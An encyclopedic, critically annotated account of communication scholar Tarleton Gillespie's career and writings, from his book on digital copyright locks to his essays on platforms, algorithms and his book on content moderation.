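# Tarleton Gillespie: career and work from digital copyright to content moderation and generative AI

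## Education, the Cornell post and the book on digital copyright

Tarleton Gillespie is an American communication scholar who studies how technology companies shape what people can say, see and do with media. He taught at Cornell University, moved to Microsoft Research in 2015, and has written books on digital copyright and on how social media companies police what their users post. Since graduate school, he has studied what happens when private companies build rules into technology that the public depends on. People who study AI governance read him because they now work on the same problem. In *Generative AI and the Politics of Visibility* (2024), he turned to AI systems that produce text and images.

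### Education and the Cornell years

Gillespie earned a BA with honours in English from Amherst College in 1994. He then switched to communication at the University of California, San Diego, where he earned an MA in 1997 and a PhD in 2002, according to his Microsoft Research staff profile, *Tarleton Gillespie*. His dissertation, *Sleight of Hand*, was about the role of law, technology and moral appeals to authorship in two copyright disputes. One was over Napster, a service for swapping music files, and the other was over DeCSS, a small program that broke the encryption on DVDs. UC San Diego's *Graduate Alumni* page lists Chandra Mukerji as chair of his committee, alongside Robert Horwitz, Carol Padden, John Caldwell and Lev Manovich.

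The same list gives a fair idea of what the department taught, or at least what its students could write about. Fred Turner, who finished in the same year as Gillespie and shared three committee members with him, connected the 1960s counterculture to *Wired* magazine. Matt Ratto (2003) studied the programmers who build the Linux operating system. Corynne McSherry (1999) wrote on who owns academic work, and later became legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Some students took the degree in "Communication (Science Studies)". Gillespie's degree did not carry that label, but his work belongs to the neighbouring field of science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society and technology shape each other.

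After his 2002 doctorate, Gillespie joined Cornell as a visiting assistant professor in the STS department and then became an assistant professor in Communication. *Bio* (2005), posted that November by the Center for Internet and Society (CIS) at Stanford, already lists him in the second post, so the 2010 start date that circulates online is at least five years too late. He was also affiliated with Information Science and STS. According to Stanford CIS's *Tarleton Gillespie*, by early 2007 he was a fellow of the centre and taught courses on new media and society and on copyright and information policy.

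Gillespie was promoted to associate professor sometime between about 2007 and 2014. Data & Society's *Tarleton Gillespie* preserves a biography from about 2007 that lists him as an assistant professor, by then in both Communication and Information Science. UC Irvine's *Tarleton Gillespie*, a profile which mentions a 2014 book of his, lists him as an associate professor in the same two departments.

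### The argument of *Wired Shut*

Gillespie's book from these years had the working title *Technology Rules*, and he expected it to come out in autumn 2006. MIT Press published it in 2007 as *Wired Shut: Copyright and the Shape of Digital Culture*. It is about digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that limit what a buyer can do with a digital film, song or book.

Under copyright law, the owner can sue after someone makes a copy, and a judge may find that the copy was "fair use", the American doctrine that excuses some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism or teaching. DRM controls copying in advance. Burk and Gillespie (2006), in *Autonomy and Morality in DRM and Anti-Circumvention Law*, give the example of someone who buys music and wants to copy it to a portable player. The law permits the copy, but DRM prevents it unless the copyright owner has programmed the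 system to allow it. In *Wired Shut*, Gillespie treats this as a "technical fix" and argues that while the public watched the Napster story and the piracy lawsuits, enforcement moved from regulating copying to regulating the design of the machines.

A digital lock cannot prevent copying on its own. Ordinary encryption protects a message between two parties from an outsider, but a film studio's customer is both the intended recipient and the person who might copy the film. DRM therefore treats the device as the trusted recipient and its owner as the threat, a reversal that Garth Mashmann picks out from the last chapter of *Wired Shut* in his review for a Syracuse University law journal. This works only if every device on the market enforces the copying restrictions. One manufacturer can undo the scheme by selling a player with a record button, and so can one programmer who works out the keys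 and publishes them.

The book's central claim, which Stanford CIS had summarised two years before it appeared, is that DRM needs support from outside the lock itself. Content companies and hardware makers need an alliance, and licences that make it binding. The law has to restrain both users who break the lock and manufacturers who refuse to go along with the alliance. Someone also has to persuade people that the whole arrangement serves the public good. Scholars call this kind of analysis sociotechnical, meaning that it studies a technology together with the people, rules, labour and institutions that make it work.

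The legal part of Gillespie's argument was not very new. *Technological Counterparts*, a reading for a Harvard course, observes that even the strongest believers in technical controls accepted that law could support them, either by penalising people who break the locks or by forcing manufacturers to comply. Gillespie adds to this by giving the commercial bargains and the public storytelling the same weight as the statute, and by asking how each came about.

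One chapter examines this storytelling through Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist. As Mashmann recounts it, Valenti argued that Hollywood was so important to the American economy that a threat to films was a threat to the economy as a whole. He called file-sharers pirates and file-sharing theft, presented artists and crews as victims whose livelihoods were at stake, and eventually suggested a link between piracy and terrorism. He did not address the open question of whether downloading a song is the same as taking a physical object. His argument also insulted the industry's own customers and seemed to attack the internet itself. To counter this problem, Valenti promised a "celestial jukebox", an online supply of films that could exist only if copyright protection became stronger first.

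Gillespie uses a speed bump to explain the general view of technology behind his case studies. A town that installs one has made a political decision about driving, but the bump cannot make exceptions, so it also slows ambulances and jolts cyclists who were not speeding. A door with a hydraulic closer likewise shuts out people too weak to push it. "Technologies choreograph our social activity, often with political consequences," he writes in a line that Mashmann quotes. Software adds a further difficulty because few people can see the rules inside a DVD player, whereas anyone can read a statute and campaign to change it.

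### A lock that held and one that did not

The DVD is the book's success story, at least from the studios' side. The order of events matters a good deal here.

The studios had an encryption system, known as CSS, ready before they released any films on DVD. It scrambled each film so that only a machine with the right keys could play it. To get the keys, companies that made DVD players had to accept the studios' terms, which is why the players often could not record, although the technology existed. The studios also used the arrangement for purposes that had little to do with piracy. Region codes, which stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing on a machine sold in another, let them charge different prices in different markets.

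Meanwhile, the industry wanted a law protecting the lock itself. Its first attempts in Washington failed, but a treaty negotiated through the World Intellectual Property Organization gave its lobbyists a second chance. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits breaking such locks and distributing tools for breaking them.

In October 1999 a small group of hackers released DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, on the internet. It had an innocent use, since Linux users had no licensed way to play the DVDs they had bought, but it also made copying possible. Film companies sued in US courts against people who had put the program online, and in *Universal v. Reimerdes* the courts upheld the DMCA.

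DVD copy protection still worked, though in a different way. A skilled person could copy a disc, but no ordinary company could sell a machine or program that did it, and most buyers went without. Fair use survived mainly for people with technical skill. Gillespie had already argued in a 2004 article, *Copyright and Commerce*, that critics who saw the DMCA purely as a copyright law were missing its larger effect. The ruling stabilised a whole commercial system for selling culture, and it also affected encryption research and journalism.

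Prosecutors in Oslo charged Jon Johansen, who was 15 at the time of the alleged offence, over the same program. SCL's *High Crimes and Misdemeanours*, an article from a British society for technology lawyers, lists the January 2003 judgment as one of three that went against the industry. The Oslo court was not applying the DMCA. One pair of cases proves little, but the same code led to different outcomes in the two countries, as one would expect if the lock's strength came largely from the law around it.

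The music industry tried something similar and failed. In response to the MP3 file, its trade association, the RIAA, started the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record companies and electronics manufacturers. The plan relied on digital watermarks hidden in the sound files and had two phases. At first, portable players would play any file, watermarked or not. Once enough people owned them, the players would begin to check for a second, "fragile" watermark and would not play pirated copies.

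The second phase never came. Record companies wanted to limit copying, while electronics companies wanted to sell machines that did whatever customers liked, so many manufacturers developed non-compliant devices alongside the compliant ones. During the negotiations, people discovered Napster, burned CDs and started playing music straight from their computers. Eventually the partners stopped meeting. Film went differently because the studios could withhold their films from any manufacturer that refused their terms, whereas music was already on sale on unencrypted CDs.

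A third case in *Wired Shut* is the "broadcast flag", a signal in digital television that would have instructed receivers not to allow copying. This time the manufacturers were willing, and the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, ordered the scheme. A court then ruled that the commission could not do this without a directive from Congress, and the plan stalled because there was no such law.

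### What locks do to users

Beyond copyright, Gillespie says that locks of this kind also change people's sense of what they may do with the things they own. He developed the point in an article, *Designed to 'effectively frustrate'* (2006), and the book has a chapter with nearly the same title. Car owners have always been able to open the bonnet, and some improved their cars. Open-source programmers do the same with software. But a DRM device is sealed, both legally and technically, and a tinkerer who tries to alter it will probably break it. Gillespie fears that, over time, people who used to take part in technology and culture will settle for consuming them.

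This is a claim about psychology and habit. The supporting material Mashmann reports compares kinds of technology, which makes the idea plausible but does not measure any change in users. This seems the least well-supported part of the book.

The paper with Dan Burk, a law professor then at Minnesota, makes a philosophical argument that needs no such evidence. Burk and Gillespie borrow from the philosopher Herbert Morris a distinction between two ways a state can deal with bad conduct. It can punish the offender, which treats them as a responsible adult who chose wrongly, or it can treat them as a patient who cannot choose, and take the choice away. DRM resembles the medical approach, they argue, because it prevents the act whether or not the user would have behaved well. They compare it to a parent who locks up the cookie jar. DRM also rules out civil disobedience, since people cannot protest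 against a rule by breaking it if they are unable to break it. And it takes away some of the law's legitimacy, because a shopper who could pocket a candy bar but doesn't is endorsing the rule in a small way, and DRM gives users no chance to do the same.

Burk and Gillespie consider the objection that society uses locks everywhere, and nobody thinks a locked front door insults the neighbours. They respond partly with a legal point. The law forgives people who break a physical lock in an emergency. The DMCA also has exceptions, for libraries and some researchers for instance, but its near-total ban on circulating the necessary tools leaves most of those people unable to use the exceptions. Their main answer is that information differs from other property because people need culture and knowledge to develop as individuals and to take part in democracy. This argument is persuasive for a textbook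 or a news archive but much weaker for an action film on DVD, and the paper does not separate the two.

### Awards and reviews

*Wired Shut* won the Outstanding Book Award for 2009 from the International Communication Association and another from the American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technologies, according to Microsoft Research. The reviews by Parsons (2011, *Review of Wired Shut*) and Mashmann were friendly or neutral. Parsons thought the book did an "excellent job" of showing how the DMCA, product design and lobbying together produced a "paracopyright" regime, a layer of control on top of copyright that restricts uses people had long taken for granted.

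The legal scholars Calandrillo and Davison (2008) asked in the subtitle of *The Dangers of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* whether the alarm over the DMCA was "much ado about nothing". Gillespie's book gives some support to their doubts. Of the three systems it follows, SDMI collapsed and the broadcast flag lost in court, so only the DVD lock ever worked as its sponsors intended. A sceptic could fairly conclude that aligning industry, law and public opinion is so difficult that it will seldom happen.

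Gillespie answered this objection before the book came out, in the summary that Stanford CIS published in 2005. He argues there that the alignments have consequences whether or not a particular DRM system succeeds. Companies that have learned to negotiate over what devices may do can negotiate again over the next device, and the DMCA stayed in force after SDMI was gone. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because a failed DRM system no longer counts as evidence against the thesis.

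## Essays on platforms and algorithms, and work as an editor

After *Wired Shut*, Gillespie turned to YouTube, which the media company Viacom was then suing over copyright infringement. He had already examined how a film lobbyist talked about piracy, and he now examined Google and YouTube's use of the word "platform" for their service. In *The Politics of 'Platforms'*, Gillespie (2010) argues that the word helped these companies make different promises to different people and play down how much they shaped what the public saw. He gave a talk with the same title at Harvard in January 2010, and the Berkman Center's announcement described such sites as "hosts, providers, and chaperones of public discourse".

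### The word "platform"

Google bought YouTube in October 2006 for $1.65 billion. In the press release, Google's chief executive called it a "media platform", and a few months later YouTube added the word to its standard description of itself, which already included "website", "forum" and "community". Gillespie went to the *Oxford English Dictionary* and sorted its 15 uses of the word into four groups:

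- Computational: a system on which other software runs, such as Windows or a games console.
- Architectural: a raised, level surface, such as a train platform. This is the oldest sense.
- Figurative: a basis for further achievement, as when a first job is a platform for a career.
- Political: at first the stage from which a candidate spoke, and later the candidate's beliefs.

YouTube's use of "platform" doesn't exactly match any of these senses but borrows from all of them. They share the image of a flat, raised place open to anyone, whose builder seems to have no part in what happens on it. The political sense fits this image least well, since a party platform takes sides. Today the word usually means a service that hosts and organises what its users post. Gillespie also uses it that way, but in this essay he treats it mainly as a claim that companies make.

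YouTube had several groups to please. It told users that they could "Broadcast Yourself" without the gatekeepers of television. Advertisers supplied almost all of its income, but most of them did not want their brands next to amateur videos. According to one report Gillespie cites, only 9 percent of what YouTube streamed to American users carried ads. So YouTube also courted professional producers. It offered amateurs a platform for sharing videos, filmmakers a platform for finding an audience, and advertisers a "marketing platform". By using the same word for all three offers, YouTube could avoid mentioning that they might conflict.

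Google wanted lawmakers to credit it for hosting speech without holding it liable for what people said. When Senator Joe Lieberman asked YouTube to remove videos that he considered Islamist training propaganda, it removed some and defended keeping the rest by saying that diverse views made it a better platform. In copyright disputes, the word "platform" made YouTube's role look smaller. American telephone companies had long avoided liability for their customers' calls because they were only "conduits". The DMCA, which also bans breaking digital locks, gives online hosts a similar protection if they do not know of specific infringements and act once someone reports them. "Platform" suggests the same neutral role. Viacom's court documents typically called YouTube a "distributor" instead.

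Gillespie objects that the picture is misleading, because these platforms have "edges". In 2008 YouTube announced that it would use an algorithm to push sexually suggestive or profane videos down its "Most Viewed" pages, so the list no longer fully reflected viewers' choices, though it still seemed to. YouTube also gave copyright owners a tool, ContentID, that found matching audio or video and issued takedown notices automatically. Warner Music used it to send thousands of notices that winter, some to musicians who had filmed themselves playing along to a record.

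### Is it only marketing?

Gillespie anticipates the objection that companies always describe themselves flatteringly. Some of his own evidence supports it, since Microsoft had applied "platform" to its media software, its shopping service and its advertising system before YouTube took up the word. He replies that most slogans disappear, but "platform" passed into ordinary speech. He adds that such words matter most once they enter law and policy, because regulators write rules to suit what they think a technology is.

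Gillespie shows that YouTube used the word "platform" with several audiences for conflicting purposes, but not that the word changed anyone's decision. The DMCA was several years older than YouTube, so the company's legal protection did not depend on its vocabulary, and Gillespie cites no judge or regulator who was swayed by the word. His best evidence is probably Viacom's choice of "distributor", which suggests that lawyers on the other side thought the label mattered, though they may have chosen it simply because it suited their legal claim. I think the essay establishes that the word was useful to YouTube but leaves its effect on the law as a hypothesis.

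Other critics wanted more attention to the technology. Nick Montfort, in *"Platforms" and Positioning*, a friendly response to the conference version of the paper, accepted that the word had broadened, but he thought scholars would understand the newer meaning better if they also studied the programmable systems that gave these services their name. Hands (2013), in *Politics, Power and 'Platformativity'*, points to Mark Zuckerberg's early wish to make Facebook "something of an operating system", with partners who depended on it. In that case "platform" described a real business strategy. Gillespie mentions that Facebook opened itself to outside developers in 2007, but he gives this little weight.

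He returned to the subject seven years later, when Uber and Airbnb were also calling themselves platforms. In *The Platform Metaphor, Revisited*, Gillespie (2017) argues that it is too late to reserve the word for programmable systems, as some wanted. He then lists four things the metaphor hides. The services are not flat, because they rank and channel everything. Their users form many communities, often with conflicting needs. The companies bear some responsibility for their effects on the public. And a great deal of human labour keeps the services running, whereas "underneath a platform is an empty, dusty space". The point about labour is the main addition to the 2010 essay. He also notes that European policymakers were more willing than American ones to hold the companies responsible. Since the metaphor was used in both places, it cannot have settled the legal question by itself.

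### Six questions about algorithms

YouTube's demoted videos led towards his next essay. In a blog post introducing it, Gillespie explained that his research on how sites manage "bad content" kept turning up algorithms, including some that quietly steered certain users away from material that stayed online. Gillespie, in *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), defines an algorithm broadly, as an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output through specified calculations. He is interested in the ones that select information for the public, such as search engines and news feeds, and he proposes six dimensions for studying them:

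1. Patterns of inclusion. Someone decides what enters the database before any ranking begins. In 2009 more than 57,000 gay-friendly books vanished from Amazon's sales lists because Amazon had wrongly categorised them as "adult", a category that its sales ranking ignored.
2. Cycles of anticipation. Providers gather data to predict what users want, and a rough guess is often enough. The recommendation site Hunch boasted that five questions let it predict a person's preferences with 80 to 85 percent accuracy.
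3. The evaluation of relevance. Nobody has an independent measure of the "most relevant" result, so engineers choose substitutes. Google's PageRank treated a link to a page as a sign of its value, and gave more weight to links from pages that themselves ranked highly.
4. The promise of algorithmic objectivity. Providers present their results as free of human interference. Google regularly did so, although it altered its image results after complaints about a racist picture of Michelle Obama.
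5. Entanglement with practice. People change their behaviour to suit an algorithm or to evade it. Napster users shared songs by "Britny Speers" so that the record industry's software would miss them.
6. The production of calculated publics. Algorithms group people together and then present the group as something real, as when Amazon recommends what "customers like you" bought.

Twitter's Trends list, for example, showed users the terms "trending" in their area. Twitter allowed profanity in tweets but excluded it from Trends before ranking the terms. The ranking considered how fast a term was rising, whether it had trended before, and whether it was spreading across separate clusters of users. A subject that people discussed steadily for weeks could therefore rank below one that surged in an afternoon. Because the list was regional, it depended mostly on the user's location and less on predictions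 of individual tastes.

Twitter had good reasons for not publishing the exact criteria or their weights, because competitors could have copied the system and spammers could have exploited it. But when a cause failed to trend, its supporters could not tell whether the formula or a decision by Twitter was responsible. Meanwhile, people added hashtags and repeatedly retweeted the same message to try to get onto the list, so the list partly measured those efforts. Twitter then presented it as what a city or country was talking about. Pollsters have to worry about whether a sample represents the population, but Twitter had data on all its users, so Gillespie asks instead what the company gained by representing them this way and whom it left out.

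He concludes that accusing such a list of bias makes little sense, because there is no unbiased list to compare it with. This goes too far, since a critic who didn't know what the perfect list would be could still show that Twitter had broken its own stated criteria or treated two similar topics differently.

In his 2014 essay, Gillespie also contrasts "algorithmic" selection with "editorial" selection by trained people. In 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Facebook had hired people to select and package the topics on its Trending list. Gillespie responded on his blog with a post titled "It's made of people!! (but we should have already known that)". His essay had pointed to the "warm human and institutional choices" behind algorithms, but the Facebook case made the contrast harder to maintain, since editors were working inside the supposedly algorithmic product.

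Malte Ziewitz (2016) made a more general criticism in *Governing Algorithms*, where he describes the literature on algorithms as a drama in two acts. In the first, scholars present algorithms as powerful, and he cites Gillespie among those who raised such concerns. In the second, they struggle to explain how that power works. Gillespie's essay fits this pattern fairly well, as it ends by suggesting that algorithms may be in some way "impenetrable". He had, however, warned readers not to put technology in the "explanatory driver's seat", and admitted that it is much easier to theorise about how algorithms change people's worldviews than to document it. *Wired Shut* had the same gap between theory and evidence on the habits of people who use locked devices.

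### The flag button

Gillespie spent the academic year 2011–12 at the Collegium de Lyon in France, on a fellowship from EURIAS, a European programme for visiting researchers. His project, "The new gatekeepers", examined how companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple decide what people may say on their services, and how they combine human reviewers, user reports and software to enforce those decisions. The French network of institutes for advanced study lists him as an assistant professor when he arrived, which suggests that Cornell promoted him in 2011 or later.

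*What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014), an essay he wrote with Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, examines how users report content. It begins with a Facebook post showing two men kissing, a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. Facebook removed the post after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, then restored it and apologised after a public outcry. Crawford and Gillespie argue that flags serve companies in two ways. They provide free labour, which mattered to a site like YouTube that was receiving more than 100 hours of video a minute. They also let a company justify removing something by saying that it acted on behalf of its "community".

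A flag is poor evidence of what a community thinks. On the video service Vine, users flagged a video with a single click and gave no reason. YouTube offered menus and a box for up to 500 characters, while Flickr users could report only that a photo had the wrong rating, not that it should be taken down. Crawford and Gillespie point out that no site had a flag for something troubling but worth keeping. The absence of flags is also hard to interpret, since people who don't flag a video may approve of it, not care, or not know that they are expected to report it.

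Crawford and Gillespie suggest that this vagueness may suit the companies. YouTube could cite flags when it removed a video and disregard them when it wanted to keep one, as it did with footage of Neda, an Iranian woman whom military police shot during the 2009 protests. This is plausible, but they infer it from the benefit to the companies and have no inside evidence of intent.

Their evidence that groups misuse flags is stronger. From 2007 a campaign called Operation Smackdown gave supporters step-by-step instructions for flagging selected YouTube videos as promoting terrorism. In 2013 Twitter added a button for reporting individual tweets, after the campaigner Caroline Criado-Perez received many rape threats. Within weeks, white supremacists were using the button to shut down feminists' accounts.

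Crawford and Gillespie propose something closer to Wikipedia's discussion pages, where users could argue about an item in public and the record would remain even if the item were removed. They acknowledge that Wikipedia was losing contributors, that its administrators were disproportionately male, and that its quality controls could shut out newcomers. They also expect open discussion to make manipulation harder, although an organised group could presumably flood a discussion page too. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts, builds on the essay and finds the same basic fault, that companies often design flags without enough thought for the users who rely on them.

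### *Media Technologies* and Culture Digitally

*The Relevance of Algorithms* appeared in *Media Technologies: Essays on Communication, Materiality, and Society*, which Gillespie edited with Pablo Boczkowski and Kirsten Foot for MIT Press in 2014. The volume brought together communication research, which had concentrated on messages and audiences, and STS, which had paid more attention to machines and the people who build them. Its central argument was that studying media technologies requires both approaches. Gillespie's announcement lists Lucy Suchman, Sonia Livingstone and his former UC San Diego classmate Fred Turner among the contributors. In one chapter, Christopher Kelty traces how ideas about freedom and the design of computers influenced each other.

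Many of these scholars' discussions also took place on Culture Digitally, a group blog that Gillespie founded with Hector Postigo of Temple University. According to its *About* page, the blog was meant to bring together research on cultural production and information technology that fell between existing disciplines. The National Science Foundation paid for it with a $106,351 grant to Temple. Grantome, a database of research grants, dates the grant from September 2010 to June 2014. The plan was for a small international group to work together online for a year, meeting in person at the start and end. Microsoft Research says the blog developed from two workshops, which were probably these meetings. According to the project's final report, the project led to more than 15 publications, and the Library of Congress archived the site. The report also concludes that online collaboration doesn't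 work without offline meetings.

Gillespie used the blog to try out ideas. "Can an Algorithm Be Wrong?", an earlier piece on Twitter Trends, appeared there first and then, slightly expanded, in the magazine *Limn*. The *Journal of Broadcasting & Electronic Media* later published some of the blog's written dialogues between scholars.

His other documented editorial work was temporary. He and his Cornell colleague Lee Humphreys edited an issue of *Information, Communication & Society* drawn from the annual conference of the Association of Internet Researchers. He also wrote or co-wrote the introduction to a 2016 conference track in Hawaii on critical and ethical studies of social media. There is no record of him holding a permanent seat on a journal's editorial board, and the *International Journal of Communication*, whose board includes Boczkowski, does not list him.

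## Microsoft Research and the book on content moderation

Gillespie had written the flag essay with Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research. In 2015 he left his associate professorship at Cornell to become a principal researcher at Microsoft Research New England, but kept an adjunct post at the university. His new colleagues announced the move in the Social Media Collective's *A very exciting announcement!* on 15 April.

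The Social Media Collective (SMC) was a group of social scientists in Microsoft's research division, with five permanent members in 2015. Gillespie, Mary Gray and Nancy Baym worked in New England, while Crawford and danah boyd were based in New York. Postdoctoral researchers and doctoral interns joined them temporarily. In Microsoft Research's *Social Media Collective*, the group describes its mission as analysing sociotechnical systems critically and making such analysis part of the company's own research agenda. Baym studied personal relationships, Gray studied power and labour, and Gillespie studied public discourse.

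On the same page, the group explains why critics of the technology industry would work for a technology company. It says it has "academic freedom and a commitment to hard questions", and that criticism of powerful companies works better when the critic knows how people inside them think.

### Why moderation is central

Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, published by Yale University Press, examines content moderation, meaning the rules, labour and software by which a service removes, restricts or demotes what users post. A member of YouTube's policy team told him that ideally the job would be to "just turn the lights on and off and sweep the floors". Gillespie thinks this janitorial picture is wrong. His argument has four premises:

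1. Every platform has rules. Without them, users would drive each other away, illegal material would stay online and advertisers would leave.
2. Enforcing the rules takes a great deal of money and work. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook received "millions" of complaints a week. Twitter reported suspending more than 636,000 accounts for terrorism alone in less than two years.
3. The rules are part of what attracts people. Anyone can build a website where people may post whatever they like, but it will probably turn into a "cesspool". A platform offers something better than that, so moderation is part of the product.
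4. Companies remove some posts, recommend others and feature a few, and they use all three methods together to adjust what each user sees. No neutral version of the service exists underneath.

He concludes that moderation is part of what defines a platform, and that companies shaping public speech so thoroughly cannot call themselves mere conduits for it.

The third premise matters most, because something can be necessary and expensive without being the product. Gillespie supports it with two stories. In 2003 the early social network Friendster kept deleting the profile of Tila Tequila, who posted revealing photos. After the fifth deletion she moved to MySpace and took 40,000 followers with her, which helped the new site at a fragile moment. In 2016 Google, Salesforce and Disney all declined to buy Twitter, and some financial journalists wondered whether harassment had made it unsellable.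 The first story shows users choosing between two sets of rules, but the second is speculation about the buyers' motives. Gillespie also makes his argument easier to win by including moderation in the definition of a platform, which excludes any service without it. Still, he makes a good case that moderation is a large part of what users are choosing.

### Three ways to find a bad post

Before a company can judge a post, someone or something has to notice it. Gillespie compares three methods, which companies often combine.

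With editorial review, staff check everything before publication. Among the largest platforms, only Apple's App Store worked this way. It could because it received hundreds of apps a day, whereas Twitter users posted about 6,000 tweets a second. Even at that volume, Apple's reviewers drifted from checking quality to making moral and political judgements. Apple rejected an app by Mark Fiore, a cartoonist who had recently won a Pulitzer Prize, because it ridiculed public figures, then reversed the decision after the press criticised it. In February 2010 Apple deleted more than 5,000 sexually suggestive apps that it had already approved, but kept *Playboy*'s app.

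Most platforms publish first and rely on users to flag problems. The flag essay had already described how organised groups exploit this, and the book adds a harder case. In 2014 Facebook suspended hundreds of drag queens for breaking its real-name rule by using their stage names. It later explained that one person had reported several hundred accounts, and that staff had missed the pattern among several hundred thousand reports of fake names a week. The man reporters identified as the source wrote that he was delivering God's punishment. His reports were correct under Facebook's rule, so a reviewer who only checks whether an account broke the rule cannot catch this kind of abuse.

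The simpler of the two forms of automatic detection looks for copies. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, turns each image into a string of numbers and compares it with a database of known child abuse images. It works well, partly because the law is clear and an American non-profit organisation maintains the database, but it cannot recognise a new image.

The other form uses machine learning to judge material that nobody has classified before. Early nudity detectors looked for large, unbroken patches of skin colour and wrongly flagged sunsets. They also detected nudity in general, though a company may want to ban only pornography. Gillespie warns that companies may widen the rule to match what the software can detect.

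Gillespie cites a detector that found 94 percent of nude images and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. In a million images, of which 10,000 show nudity, it would catch 9,400 and wrongly flag 49,500, so about five of every six flagged images would be mistakes. If the mistakes affect people with dark skin more often because the training images contained few of them, Gillespie considers that a public problem of fairness and not just an inconvenience.

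Gillespie wrote that algorithms were "simply incapable" of the interpretation needed to decide whether something is offensive. That claim has aged, because current language models can take context into account and apply a written policy to a post they have never seen. His other objection has lasted better: people disagree about what is offensive, and software that learns from past decisions will repeat the preferences of whoever made them.

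All three methods leave difficult decisions to people, whom the companies mostly kept out of sight. In May 2017 the *Guardian* published instructions Facebook had written for its moderators, many of them outsourced workers. Fourteen countries had laws against Holocaust denial, but Facebook blocked it only in the four that had pursued the matter with the company. One Facebook employee told Gillespie that the work resembled a parcel service: "Facebook just delivers deletion packages to people."

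### Breastfeeding photographs on Facebook

Gillespie devotes a chapter to a dispute, lasting about a decade, over Facebook's removal of photographs of women breastfeeding. Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 or over in September 2006, and within a year it was deleting these photographs and suspending some of the women who had posted them. The standard notice cited a rule against "nudity, drug use, or other obscene content" but often did not identify the photograph, so some women had to compare their online albums with the copies on their computers to find out what was missing.

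The women accused Facebook of hypocrisy, since a quick search turned up plenty of sexualised pictures of breasts that it had not removed. They also argued that if people rarely saw breastfeeding, new mothers would be less likely to try it or to persist, and babies' health would suffer. Many of the women Gillespie interviewed were already campaigning for the right to breastfeed in public, and he says he chose them for being outspoken rather than typical.

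Users protesting Facebook's restrictions on breastfeeding photos organised on the site itself, and by December 2008 one protest group had more than 80,000 members. That month, two dozen women breastfed outside the company's headquarters, and the next day 11,000 users changed their profile pictures to breastfeeding images.

Facebook replied that it objected to fully exposed breasts, not to breastfeeding. A spokesperson conceded that nudity was not always obscene but said that staff were reviewing thousands of complaints a day, and "we'd rather just leave it at nudity and draw the line there". Hundreds of hurried reviewers can apply a rule about nipples more consistently than a rule about whether a picture has social value. But reviewers misapplied even this simple rule, and women collected examples of deleted photographs that showed no nipple. After more protests in 2012, Facebook changed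 its policy in 2014 to allow photographs of "women actively engaged in breastfeeding", but some removals continued.

Gillespie notes that other users had presumably flagged the photographs, and that the new policy overrode their values. He concludes that no version of the rule could have satisfied everyone, which leaves the question of who gets a say in it. It took years of protests and bad press for the women to get one.

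### What platforms owe the public

In the United States, Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from being held liable as publishers for what their users say. They keep this protection if they choose to remove some of it. Gillespie objects that Congress asked for nothing in return. The companies may moderate as they like, or hardly at all, with no duty to meet any public standard. The law also predates social media, and Congress wrote it with internet access providers and early discussion boards in mind. He does not propose simply making companies liable for everything, and he describes how countries with strict liability, such as China, use it to make companies censor on the government's behalf.

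He makes several proposals of his own, and admits that some are "politically untenable and economically outlandish":

- Platforms should show users far more of what they know about a post and how they moderate it.
- Users should be able to share the results of their flagging. Someone could subscribe to a "collective lens" that hides videos which many others have labelled violent, or one that a trusted organisation runs. YouTube would not have to delete the videos.
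- Blocks and preferences should follow users from one platform to another, so that someone who has blocked a harasser on Twitter does not meet him again on Snapchat.
- Companies should stop treating popularity as a measure of value, since cruelty is often popular.
- For ten years, every new employee should be a woman, a queer person or a person of colour.

These demands rest on a more general one, that companies share the judgement involved in moderation with the public, and not only the work. Facebook tried something like this from 2009, when it let users veto a policy change if 30 percent of them voted. Only 0.038 percent took part in a 2012 vote, and although most of them opposed the change, Facebook made it and abolished the veto. Gillespie calls the vote a "clumsy first step" that Facebook should have improved. The turnout suggests that most users do not want to govern a platform, which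 is a problem for his whole approach. He suggests that software could infer people's civic values from what they already do online, but admits that he does not know how to build this.

The book was timely. Farrell (2018) published an interview with Gillespie, *This is why Alex Jones has been able to get away with exploiting social media*, within a day of Apple, Facebook and YouTube banning material from Jones, a conspiracy theorist. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) repeated the book's main claim, that decisions about what to delete are central to these companies' identities. Gillespie also adapted parts of the book for lawyers in *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries*, an article in a Georgetown law journal.

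A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Gillespie should have said more about attempts to manipulate moderation, which were becoming more frequent and more sophisticated. The reviewer wrote that Gillespie covers them mostly where he discusses platforms asking users for help. The objection seems fair, and it also applies to his proposals. A group that can organise false flags could also organise false labels for a collective lens, although the damage would be smaller because people could unsubscribe.

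### Essays after the book

Gillespie returned to automation in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, published in *Big Data & Society* in August 2020. He argues that a platform too big for people to moderate well may be too big, in response to companies that often say they have grown so large that they must automate moderation.

That year he and eight other scholars published a research agenda, *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, in *Internet Policy Review*. They argued that scholars and policymakers paid too much attention to a few large American companies and to whichever scandal was in the news.

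The book already had a chapter on hiding posts without deleting them. In 2013, for instance, Tumblr stopped showing posts from "adult" blogs in its search results, so new readers could hardly find them, though existing followers could still read them. In *Do Not Recommend?* (2022), Gillespie argues that this kind of demotion has become a normal part of moderation. Platforms use software to identify posts that come close to breaking a rule and recommend them less. People usually notice when a post disappears but may never learn that it has been demoted, which makes demotion much harder to contest.

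*The Fact of Content Moderation*, a short essay published in *Media and Communication* in March 2023, is addressed to other researchers. Although his own book had ended with a list of fixes, Gillespie urges them not to spend all their effort solving the platforms' problems, and to ask what it means for a society to have private moderation on this scale at all.

### Can a Microsoft employee be an independent critic?

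On the social network Mastodon, where he posts as tarleton, Gillespie describes himself as an "independent-minded academic" who is critical of the tech industries and works for Microsoft, which he jokingly calls "perplexing". In July 2025 he advertised a job at the lab and mentioned its "open publication policy".

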